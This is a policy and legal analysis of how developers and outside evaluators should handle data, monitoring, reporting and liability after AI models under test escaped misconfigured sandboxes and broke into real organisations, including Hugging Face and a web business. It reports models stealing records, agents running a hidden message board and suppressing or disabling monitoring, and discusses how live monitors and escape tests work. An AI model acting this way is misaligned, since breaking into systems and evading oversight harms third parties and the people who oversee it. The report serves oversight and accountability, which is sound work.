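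The developer can also withdraw the model, though it has to find every copy. OpenAI withdrew the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in because of the model's behaviour, not any data in its weights. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down and the weights were locked away. Six days later it found another saved version that was still running. It also stopped training and using models derived from the original, and a developer would have to consider doing the same if the problem were stolen data.

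### Keeping evidence without keeping it in use

Deleting data quickly can harm the people that deletion is supposed to protect. The owner of the database needs to know which customers to warn and which passwords to change, and the transcript may be the only detailed record. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) asks companies whether their logs would still exist when needed to reconstruct an incident. The law may also forbid deletion. Republican attorneys general have demanded that OpenAI preserve records of its incident, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records in AI agent hacking*.

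In OpenAI's case, the Hugging Face credentials in the agents' outside account helped connect two previously separate investigations. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the files to clean up the account before examining them, they would have destroyed that link.

An earlier clean-up went less well. Agents had been using an internal package server as a message board. In early July OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild also cleared the message board, which the leaders handling the incident did not know about. The preserved storage therefore did not help them at the time, and agents had built a new board by 8 July.

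A developer can reduce the conflict by quarantining the material, which means moving the original records to separate storage under new keys, blocking their use in training and ordinary research, logging every access and setting a date for review. OpenAI did roughly this with its research model when it moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the keys. The same approach would suit a transcript that contains a stranger's data.

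Most investigators don't need the customers' names. The developer can give them a redacted version in which each real person always has the same label, such as "user 17", so they can still follow what the model did. But redaction can spoil some research. Anthropic showed tool results from a Mythos 5 run, in isolation, to instances of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases. Replacing real addresses and certificates with invented ones might have removed the clues Anthropic was asking about.

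For that kind of work, and for disputes about what the model took, someone has to keep an exact copy. The developer could encrypt the original and split the key among itself, the evaluator and an independent third party, so that it takes any two of them to open the file. The owner of the data would get a hash of the encrypted file to check later that nobody had altered it. Once the review date has passed and no legal hold applies, the three parties would destroy their parts of the key. This works only if the developer has already erased the unencrypted copies, so the search still has to come first.

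The review date shouldn't depend on the developer's convenience alone. When Anthropic published its July report, it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations, which could hardly ask Anthropic to return or delete its data. Anthropic has since notified all the affected parties. Until an owner has had a fair chance to see what the model took, keeping a sealed copy is probably safer for them than deleting the data and certifying the deletion.

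## Where the data is stored and which laws govern it

Each copy of a test's data can be stored in one country and processed in another, and one or more governments, possibly including a third country's, can order the holder to hand it over. A developer that promises to store prompts in London can still run the model in Virginia and may still have to obey an American warrant.

### What a regional API option covers

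Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* uses "data residency" only for where data is stored and "inference residency" for where the model runs. The table draws on Anthropic's *Data residency* and OpenAI's customer guide to compare what the two developers offer on their own APIs. "Europe" means the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
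| Where it will store content | The US, Europe, the UK, the United Arab Emirates or any of six other countries | The US only |
| Where it will run the model | The US or Europe; the Emirates for a few models | The US only, or anywhere (the default) |
| Surcharge | 10% on eligible models released since 5 March 2026 | 10% for US-only processing on recent models |
| Which governments can demand the content | No promise | No promise |

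An evaluator in Berlin can have OpenAI store and process its data in Europe. One in London can have its data stored in the UK, but OpenAI may process the content elsewhere and keep it there temporarily. Neither evaluator can keep stored data in Europe with Anthropic's own API, so they would have to use Claude through a cloud company with European regions, such as Amazon.

OpenAI's promise covers only listed models and endpoints, so an evaluator can't assume it covers an unreleased model. It also excludes account details, billing records and usage statistics, which could contain clues to a coming release, as could an evaluator's monitoring logs. For any region outside the US, the customer also needs OpenAI's approval for one of the restricted logging settings.

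None of these options affects the evaluator's copy. OpenAI's regional options don't cover storage outside the region that results from the location of the customer's own infrastructure. If an evaluator in Singapore chooses the European option, OpenAI may keep everything it stores in Europe while the full transcript is also on a disk in Singapore. Anthropic similarly warns in *Enable US-only inference for your organization*, a guide for business customers, that a connected service such as Slack may process data outside the US whatever the customer has chosen for Claude.

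### A French shop's customers in a Berlin test

Suppose a developer in California has its model tested by an evaluator in Berlin, which runs the harness itself on Amazon servers it rents in Frankfurt. A network error gives the model access to the internet, and it breaks into a French online shop and prints 300 customer records.

| Copy | Where it is | Data protection law | Who could demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
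| The shop's database | France | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | French authorities |
| The evaluator's transcript, logs and disks | Frankfurt | GDPR | German authorities, and US authorities through Amazon |
| The developer's API logs | Europe if a regional option applies, otherwise probably the US | GDPR, arguably | US authorities and courts |
| Any copy the developer makes for research | Probably the US | GDPR, arguably | US authorities and courts |

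Article 3 of the GDPR covers processing by an organisation's establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are. The Berlin evaluator clearly falls under it.

The developer's position is less clear. It may have a European subsidiary, but a Californian team testing an unreleased model might work independently of that office. The GDPR also applies to a company abroad if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A model that takes a customer table while looking for a flag isn't doing either in any ordinary sense. A regulator could argue that the test was part of preparing a product for European customers, but that would be a strained reading of the law.

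If the evaluator were in London, it would be subject to the UK GDPR, whose articles are nearly the same as the EU's. The EU's GDPR might then not apply directly to either holder of the stolen records, even though all 300 people live in France.

When the Berlin harness sends the records to an API in the US, the evaluator is exporting personal data. Articles 44 to 49 of the GDPR allow this only on certain grounds, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or the Commission's standard contractual clauses, signed by the parties. Those clauses have an annex where the parties list whose data they will transfer and what kind. The developer and evaluator are unlikely to have listed the customers of a shop they didn't know about. The clauses could still oblige the developer to protect the data it received, but they couldn't make the original collection lawful.

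A European API region would avoid some of this. It wouldn't help if the developer's American staff opened the logs from California, because European regulators also treat remote access by a separate company abroad as a transfer.

### Controller or processor, when nobody meant to collect the data

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Article 26 adds joint controllers, who make those decisions together. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains the three roles in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). A party's role depends more on what it actually decides than on what the contract calls it.

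A processor can make some decisions of its own, usually including which software to use. According to National Law Review's *Can processor decide what data to process*, the EDPB reserves the "essential means" for the controller. These are decisions closely tied to the purpose and scope of the processing, such as whose data to process, how long to keep it and who may see it.

The EDPB treats an organisation as a controller even if it wasn't targeting personal data or wrongly believed that it had none. This rules out an argument that the developer and evaluator might both make, that there is no controller because nobody decided to process the French customers' data. They did decide to run an agent and to record whatever it read. The EDPB's position seems right, since otherwise the most careless organisations would have the fewest duties.

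The roles are easier to assign one operation at a time. JD Supra's *EDPB Controller-Processor Guidelines* describes a German state's guidance that takes this approach, under which an organisation is jointly responsible only for the steps it helped to determine. The organisation can be a controller for those steps without seeing the data. In the 2019 *Fashion ID* case, the EU's Court of Justice similarly found that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

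The developer and evaluator are probably joint controllers when they collect the records. The developer supplied the model and wanted the results, while the evaluator supplied the task and the network. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board publishes guidelines on the concepts of controller* explains that there is no joint control where one party could do the processing without the other, but neither party could have run this test alone.

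If the evaluator decides how long to keep the transcript and disks, it is a controller. If the developer decides and the evaluator only follows instructions, the evaluator looks more like a processor. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard requires independent evaluators to control the scope and methods of their work, so they don't fit the role of processor well.

When a developer answers API requests, ordinary contracts usually make it a processor for its customer. If it also studies or replays the run for its own research, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that work.

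Amazon, which rents the servers to the evaluator, is a processor because it stores whatever the evaluator puts on them and has no purpose of its own for the records.

The tests that Irregular hosted for Anthropic are harder to classify. Anthropic wrote the prompt and probably ran the harness, which suggests that Irregular was a processor. But Irregular designed the scenarios and used one environment with several developers, so it apparently made some important decisions itself. If the GDPR applied at all, joint control of the data collection seems more likely, though the contracts could show otherwise.

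### Deletion, requests and breach notices

Article 28(3)(g) requires a processor to delete or return all personal data, as the controller chooses, when its services end. The processor may keep a copy only if EU or member-state law requires it. When an evaluator runs repeated tests for the same developer, it is unclear when the services end, a problem that METR's rule about departing customers also has. A contract could address this by treating each test as a separate service.

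A customer of the French shop can also request erasure under Article 17, which covers data that a controller has processed unlawfully. Article 12 gives the controller a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. Joint controllers have to agree on who handles these requests, but Article 26 lets the customer approach either one. If the evaluator erases the record, Article 19 requires it to inform everyone it gave the record to, including the developer and any outside investigator, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

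A customer who might sue may want the data locked away rather than erased, to preserve the evidence. Article 18 lets people ask a controller to do this, and Article 17 has an exception to erasure for data that a controller needs for legal claims. Locking the data away is close to the quarantine that OpenAI used for its research model.

All of this depends on the customer knowing about the test. Article 14 requires a controller that obtained someone's data from another source to tell them, usually within a month, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. That exception would be hard to claim for 300 people whose email addresses are known. The message should probably come from the shop, because customers might mistake an email from an unknown AI evaluator for a scam.

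The shop has its own deadline under Article 33, which gives a controller 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires it to tell the affected people. But the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, the party that caused the harm held the main record of it, which affects when victims can work out whether they have to notify anyone. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. If one of them was an EU company that received the message that day, its 72 hours ran out on 30 July, the day Anthropic published its report.

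Article 33 is ordinarily read as covering breaches of a controller's own data, so the developer, which broke into someone else's system, has no matching deadline. An evaluator acting as a processor must report breaches of the data it handles to its controller without undue delay, but no GDPR article clearly requires the developer or the evaluator to warn the shop within a fixed time. Their contract should probably set a deadline for that warning.

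Developers don't always meet the deadlines that do apply to them. In October 2026, Anthropic had a breach involving its business service, unrelated to evaluations. 서 and 최 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고…'72시간 의무' 위반 논란*, report that Anthropic notified South Korea's privacy regulator 21 days after learning of the intrusion and its customers after 28, although Korean law also sets a 72-hour limit. The regulator opened an investigation on 10 November. The maximum fine for each late notice is 30 million won (about $20,000), a weak deterrent for a company of that size.

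The EU may relax the GDPR. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on the changes in October 2026. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) explains that the proposal would lengthen deadlines and revise which breaches organisations have to report, but that no duty has changed yet. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, so it would still cover customer records in a transcript.

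Training on the stolen records would be a separate problem. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its 4 December *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that training AI models on private communications breaks the GDPR. It was worried about people whose messages an agent reads because someone they wrote to had connected it to an account. At least one person has agreed to the access in those cases, whereas nobody had agreed when Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company and collected chat histories, so the case for training on those would be weaker still.

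### Orders from governments and courts

Storing data abroad protects it from US prosecutors less than many customers might expect. In 2013, prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused, arguing that US warrants didn't apply to data stored there. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. A company under US jurisdiction that offers communications, storage or computing services to the public must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

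To obtain data from European servers under the CLOUD Act, investigators need a warrant or other legal process in a criminal case, and they normally need a warrant for the content of files. The Berlin evaluator doesn't offer such services and may have no American office, so a prosecutor who wanted its transcripts would probably go to Amazon. If the evaluator had encrypted them with keys that Amazon didn't have, Amazon could hand over only unreadable files, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require Amazon to break the encryption. Controlling the keys therefore protects the evaluator's copy better than storing it in Frankfurt instead of Ohio.

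The developer is easier to reach. A US court can order an American company to produce its own records, whichever region the evaluator selected.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order doesn't by itself justify handing over personal data from the EU. Without a suitable international agreement, the company needs another ground in the GDPR for both the disclosure and the transfer. Amazon could therefore receive a US warrant for the Frankfurt disks and be barred by EU law from complying with it. Britain has reduced this kind of conflict through an agreement with the US, in force since October 2022, that lets each country's authorities send orders about serious crimes directly to the other's companies.

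### When the evaluator is a government

UK AISI is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers its records. Anyone can request them, and the department normally has 20 working days to answer. A confidentiality agreement with a developer doesn't remove this duty. The Act also covers records that a private contractor holds on a public body's behalf.

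The exemptions are wide. The department can withhold personal data and material whose release would harm national security or a company's commercial interests, although for some of these it has to weigh the public interest in disclosure. It can also withhold information it obtained from someone else in confidence. That exemption would probably cover a developer's technical documents, but it is less certain to cover a transcript that UK AISI produced itself. A transcript of a dangerous cyber test would most likely stay secret on security grounds. A developer might have more trouble blocking the release of a summary of how many runs went wrong, and UK AISI published those numbers voluntarily in its July case.

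Public-records duties also limit deletion. Once someone has requested a record, destroying it to prevent disclosure is a criminal offence. Under the Public Records Act 1958, departments select records of lasting value and normally transfer them to the National Archives by the time they are 20 years old. Most transcripts will probably never qualify, but UK AISI has to decide that under its own disposal rules. A private company could more easily promise a developer that it will destroy everything after 30 days. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is subject to similar federal laws on public access and record-keeping.

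### The order to keep ChatGPT and API logs

A lawsuit can extend how long a provider keeps data, even for customers uninvolved in the dispute. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles in training. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for copied text. The order covered paying customers' API outputs, which OpenAI had until then kept for 30 days (Willison, 2025, *5th June 2025*).

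According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered most ChatGPT plans and API customers without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also had no effect on customers using zero-retention endpoints, because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers to preserve. The judge had told OpenAI to stop deleting records but hadn't required it to create new ones. Endpoints that store data regardless of the zero-retention setting were an exception.

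An evaluator that ran a test on ordinary terms on 20 May 2025 could have expected OpenAI to delete the logs by 19 June. Instead, OpenAI kept them in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. The court order didn't apply to the evaluator's own transcript, since the evaluator wasn't a party to the case, so the evaluator could have deleted its copy on schedule.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved on 9 October. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI had to keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts and the older data, except data from the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. Later in October, OpenAI confirmed that it still held some data from April to September. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times'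 lawsuit* shows that there were still new court filings in the lawsuit in October 2026.

The European exception seems to depend on where a conversation came from rather than whose data it contained. Logs from the Berlin evaluator would probably have qualified for it. If a Californian evaluator's agent had taken the records of the same 300 French customers, the logs would have counted as American and stayed in the store.

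The GDPR only partly protects a company that obeys an order like this. Article 17 excuses the company from erasing data that EU or member-state law requires it to keep, but an American court order isn't EU law. The company would have to rely on the exception for legal claims and show that it needed that particular data, which is hard to do for every log from millions of unrelated customers.

### What EU law requires developers to keep

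The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested them. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them and track serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets specific time periods for these duties for companies that sign it. Suppose the Berlin run is on 1 October 2026, the developer documents the break-in on 15 October, the model goes on sale in the EU on 1 November, and the evaluator's contract ends on 31 December.

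| Record | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary API logs | The developer deletes them by 31 October 2026 |
| The evaluator's copy of personal data, if it is a processor | It deletes or returns the data after 31 December 2026 |
| Documentation of the break-in, if it counts as a serious incident | The developer keeps it until at least 15 October 2031 |
| Detailed description of the evaluation and its results | The developer keeps it until at least 1 November 2036 |
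| Anything under a legal hold | Its holder keeps it until the hold ends |

The dates conflict less than they seem to, because the ten-year rule covers a description of the evaluation, including its strategy and results, rather than every transcript. A developer can describe the Berlin test fully without naming any of the shop's customers. The code also makes the five-year rule subject to other EU law and allows redaction in incident reports to comply with that law. A developer therefore can't use the code to justify keeping the 300 records until 2031.

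The code's rule against storing or analysing outside test runs without the evaluator's permission causes more trouble, because developers who sign the code must also analyse the root cause of a serious incident, including the outputs that led to it and the inputs behind them. A developer that kept nothing can only report that the information is missing or ask the evaluator for the transcript. An evaluator could give permission in advance for incidents only, which would prevent the developer from keeping the evaluator's tasks the rest of the time.

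Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can demand a developer's documentation even if the developer stores all of it in California, because its authority comes from the model being sold in the EU.

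The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules include a duty to keep automatic logs for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The high-risk rules would rarely apply to a capture-the-flag test, and the postponement didn't change the duties for general-purpose models.

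## Who is responsible when the evaluator runs the test environment

When one company supplies the model and another supplies the machines, each can easily assume that the other has taken care of safety. The Irregular incidents showed that it was unclear who confirmed that the test environment matched the plan, who watched the runs live, who kept and reviewed the network logs, who had to warn victims and other customers, and who would pay for any harm.

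On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published practices for outside cyber testers and asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to commit to them. It had already resumed outside tests on these terms and said it was following them internally too. Irregular had announced its own planned changes about two weeks earlier.

| Gap | Anthropic's practices for partners | Irregular's promised changes |
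|---|---|---|
| Confirming the configuration | Check the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape, confirm that the task is solvable and state the scope in the prompt | Document each set-up with the customer and recheck invented company names before each run |
| Watching runs live | Run a monitor that alerts a person and ends any run that leaves its scope | Add more layers of detection |
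| Keeping and reviewing network logs | Monitor network activity during the run | Use better log-monitoring tools and review more by hand |
| Warning victims and other customers | Nothing | Agree in advance on how to share transcripts and coordinate |
| Paying for harm | Nothing | Nothing |

Anthropic's text sets no terms for how long a partner may keep data or where it may store it. A partner could follow every practice in the text and still keep a third party's customer records for years, in any country. Private contracts may cover this. Irregular promised an open whitepaper on best practices but does not appear to have published it by early December.

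### Confirming the configuration

Under Anthropic's practices, a test environment has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the environment. The practices call for checking this configuration before every evaluation, but don't specify who checks it or what evidence the developer gets.

The basic check for internet access is to tell a machine in the environment to fetch a public web page, which should fail. Whoever runs the harness can do this, because the harness already sends commands to those machines. Anthropic probably ran the harness in the Irregular tests, so it could have found the open connection in seconds without seeing Irregular's network settings. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating the internet access paths would have helped.

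The tester also has to know which machines should be offline. Irregular's plan to write down each set-up's assumptions addresses the misunderstanding behind the incidents more directly than a technical check would. The two work best together, because the check can confirm that the machines match the document. Ideally, both companies would sign the document, and someone who didn't build the environment would run the check. Developers make these mistakes too. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

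Anthropic also wants partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. A person supervises closely, the environment has no internet access, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it escapes. This helps find unknown flaws like the one OpenAI's models exploited in July, which a simple connection test would have missed. But if a model fails in all of 100 escape attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and a pre-release job can involve thousands of runs.

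Partners should also confirm that each task is solvable, since a model that cannot reach its target tends to look for one elsewhere. The prompt should list the targets, permitted actions and network limits, with the limits phrased as instructions. If someone misconfigures the network, "You should not access the internet" still applies, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as simulated.

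A stated scope is weak protection by itself. Anthropic rebuilt elements of the incidents in simulation, including an exercise with no solution inside its stated scope. In the capture-the-flag replication, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to real systems, but they are too high for anyone to rely on the prompt to contain a model.

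### Watching the runs live

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after an evaluation ended. It says its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

Its practices now ask the evaluator to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. If a run goes outside the scope of the exercise, an automated monitor alerts a person and ends the run. Ending the run automatically matters because staff can misjudge an alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they advised against stopping the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

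An evaluator can't always do what Anthropic asks. If the developer runs the harness, the evaluator doesn't normally see the model's reasoning and the developer doesn't see the evaluator's network, so neither could run the full monitor alone in an arrangement like the one behind the Irregular incidents. Two monitors, each able to stop the run, would be more practical. The developer's would check every tool call before the harness carries it out, and the evaluator's would check every connection leaving the test machines.

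Anthropic has built a monitor for its own evaluations that blocks suspicious tool calls before they run. It also reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Anthropic already knew what that behaviour looked like, so this doesn't show how well the monitors would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

False alarms may be the bigger practical problem. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate actions and each run has 300 actions. If the errors are independent, the chance that a run finishes without a false alarm is

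0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%.

In a job of 10,000 runs, the monitor would wrongly stop about 2,600. To check them all within 72 hours, staff would have to review one about every 100 seconds. An evaluator with a deadline would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

A rule against outside connections avoids most of this trouble when the test should be offline, but it helps much less when the test needs the internet. For those tests, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. It doesn't say what happens if they can't, though the sensible answer is to run the test offline and accept less realistic results.

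The monitor also has to be somewhere the model can't reach. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint against it, as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

### Keeping and reviewing the network logs

A live monitor can miss things, so someone also needs to keep the network logs and read them later. Anthropic's practices don't require either, so an evaluator could monitor its network throughout a run and delete the logs that evening.

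Irregular has difficulty telling a real attack from thousands of simulated ones mainly in logs of traffic between simulated machines. Far fewer connections go to the outside. Recording the time and the two addresses for one connection takes roughly 100 bytes, so a log of one connection to each of the roughly 9,000 targets that Anthropic's internal research model scanned would be about 1 megabyte.

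An evaluator could keep a log of outside connections for a year at almost no cost. The longest delay in discovering an Irregular incident was about seven months, so a year would have been long enough. Network addresses can count as personal data, but such a log is far less sensitive than a transcript that contains a stranger's database.

The evaluator shouldn't be the only one to review this log, because it may have made the mistake the log would expose. The evaluator could send the developer a list of the public addresses each run contacted. The developer could compare the list with its transcripts, and neither side would need the other's full records. In July, such a list would also have shown Anthropic which runs to search.

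### Casar's letters

In their letter of 10 August, Casar and 21 colleagues asked Anthropic whether it had verified Irregular's environment, why Irregular had missed the incidents, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review Irregular's logging. They also asked Anthropic to release its logs.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. He quoted Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents", and objected that nobody outside the company could test that claim without the logs.

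Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network activity before 23 July, such as unexpected outbound traffic, whether anyone had collected network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He set a deadline of 15 September.

Neither company appears to have answered publicly. Their earlier statements suggest some logs existed, since Anthropic said both companies could have reviewed "transcripts or network logs more thoroughly" and Irregular said it reviewed "all relevant logs" after the discovery. Those statements don't establish whose job it was to read the logs before the discovery.

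Anthropic addressed some of Casar's other questions in the assessment it published on 9 September. Casar had asked whether the company could confirm that the three July incidents were the only ones, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth. It also published many of the results he had requested from its follow-up experiments.

*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's reply. A letter from members of Congress is only a request, however many sign it. A congressional committee would normally have to issue a subpoena to force a company to produce its logs.

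### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and they can extend it if both agree. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. These terms are much more generous than those in the Hugging Face case, where investigators had six days of supervised access.

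If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, possibly because the two organizations extended the work.

The access Anthropic describes covers its own transcripts and staff. Irregular would have to separately open its network logs and make its engineers available, and neither company has said publicly that Irregular will. Without that, METR could explain well what the models did but might not be able to determine why nobody noticed the traffic.

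METR's other recent work for Anthropic shows how much the publication terms could matter. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still give its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence. If the incident report had similar gaps, Casar and the victims would have to take much of it on trust.

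### Warning victims and other customers

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, four days after stopping its own cyber evaluations, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. During those six days, another developer could have run tests in the same environment without knowing about the open connection. There is no public evidence that this caused further harm, and Irregular fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July.

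Irregular then waited for its customers' statements before publishing its own account, "out of respect for their respective processes". There is a reasonable case for waiting. An evaluator's contracts usually forbid it from discussing a client's tests, and even naming the client may reveal that an unreleased model exists. Early accounts can also be wrong. Anthropic, for instance, later withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed. And developers might be slower to report a mistake to an evaluator that would immediately tell their competitors.

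The case for warning others immediately is that they can act on the information. A victim can change its stolen passwords and look for files the model left behind, and another developer can stop its tests. Waiting for every customer to finish its own legal review lets the slowest one delay the warning for everyone.

The two arguments mostly concern different information. On 27 July, Irregular could have told every customer that machines in a particular environment had internet access and advised them to stop their runs, without naming a client or including any model output. Only Irregular knew which customers had used the environment, so nobody else could have warned them all. Details about who was involved and what their models did could wait, at least for a few weeks.

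Victims need more detail than other customers do, including which accounts and records the model reached and when. They don't need to know which unreleased model was involved, so telling them shouldn't cause much delay either.

Irregular's proposed framework for sharing transcripts would help with the investigation after an incident. Transcripts contain the developer's confidential outputs and may contain the victim's data, so it makes sense to agree in advance who can receive them. But a framework that covers only transcripts wouldn't speed up warnings, which don't require a transcript. The contract should set a separate, much shorter deadline for warnings, perhaps 24 hours, and let the evaluator issue them without the client's permission.

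Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and reach theirs. This is good advice for companies with such agreements, but the web business that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked had no obvious reason to sign a contract with an AI evaluator. It just had a name similar to that of an invented company. To protect third parties like this one, the developer and evaluator would have to agree with each other to notify them, or the law would have to require it.

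### What incident-reporting laws require

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes California's SB 53 as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. The law requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

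The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

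The Irregular incidents probably don't qualify. Nobody was hurt, the known damage is far below $1 billion, and Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. If they had qualified, Anthropic would have had until 8 August to report the incidents it identified on 24 July.

SB 53 places the duty to report on the company that trained the model, so an evaluator that only tests it has none. The developer's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. If Irregular had noticed the break-ins in May and told nobody, no deadline would have started for Anthropic. An evaluator could still report an incident voluntarily, if its contract allowed it, through the process the law provides for members of the public.

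The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar structure but shorter deadlines. A developer that signs it agrees to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. This could cover a break-in that injures nobody, although it is unclear how serious the breach has to be. The code doesn't give evaluators a matching duty either.

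CFO Dive reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would require reports of critical safety incidents and create an undersecretary of commerce to receive them. Whether the Act would cover cases like Irregular's would depend largely on whether the final definition of these incidents includes ordinary data theft and whether evaluators have to report too.

Reporting a break-in to a government also doesn't warn the victim. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to contact an organisation that its model broke into, and the GDPR sets no clear deadline for doing so. A short amendment could require whichever company discovers the break-in, developer or evaluator, to notify the affected organisation within a few days.

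### Who pays for the harm

The developer and evaluator can divide the cost between themselves by contract. Such contracts commonly include an indemnity (a promise by one side to cover the other's losses), a cap on how much either side owes, and a requirement to carry insurance. These terms don't bind a victim who didn't sign the contract.

Suppose a web business spends $2 million investigating a break-in and repairing its systems. A court finds the developer and the evaluator negligent and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the evaluator. Under California's rules for economic losses, the business can collect the full $2 million from either. If the developer pays, it could normally recover $800,000 from the evaluator. But if their contract caps the evaluator's liability at $500,000, the developer bears $1.5 million.

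To win a negligence case, the business would have to show that the companies owed it a duty of care, that they failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused its loss. The failure looks fairly easy to show, since one connection test would probably have revealed the problem. The duty is more doubtful, because US courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses when the two sides have no contract and nobody has suffered an injury or property damage. Whether stolen or deleted data counts as property damage is contested. The business's own weak passwords could also reduce the award.

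The business would also need evidence that the defendants mostly hold, so Casar's question about the network logs could matter a great deal. If someone at either company saw unexpected traffic in May and did nothing, the later break-ins were foreseeable. If nobody looked, the companies could say they didn't know, and the business would have to argue that they should have looked.

Neither company could defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using that defence. Either company could still argue that something else caused the harm, so the developer could blame the evaluator's network and the evaluator could blame the developer's prompt.

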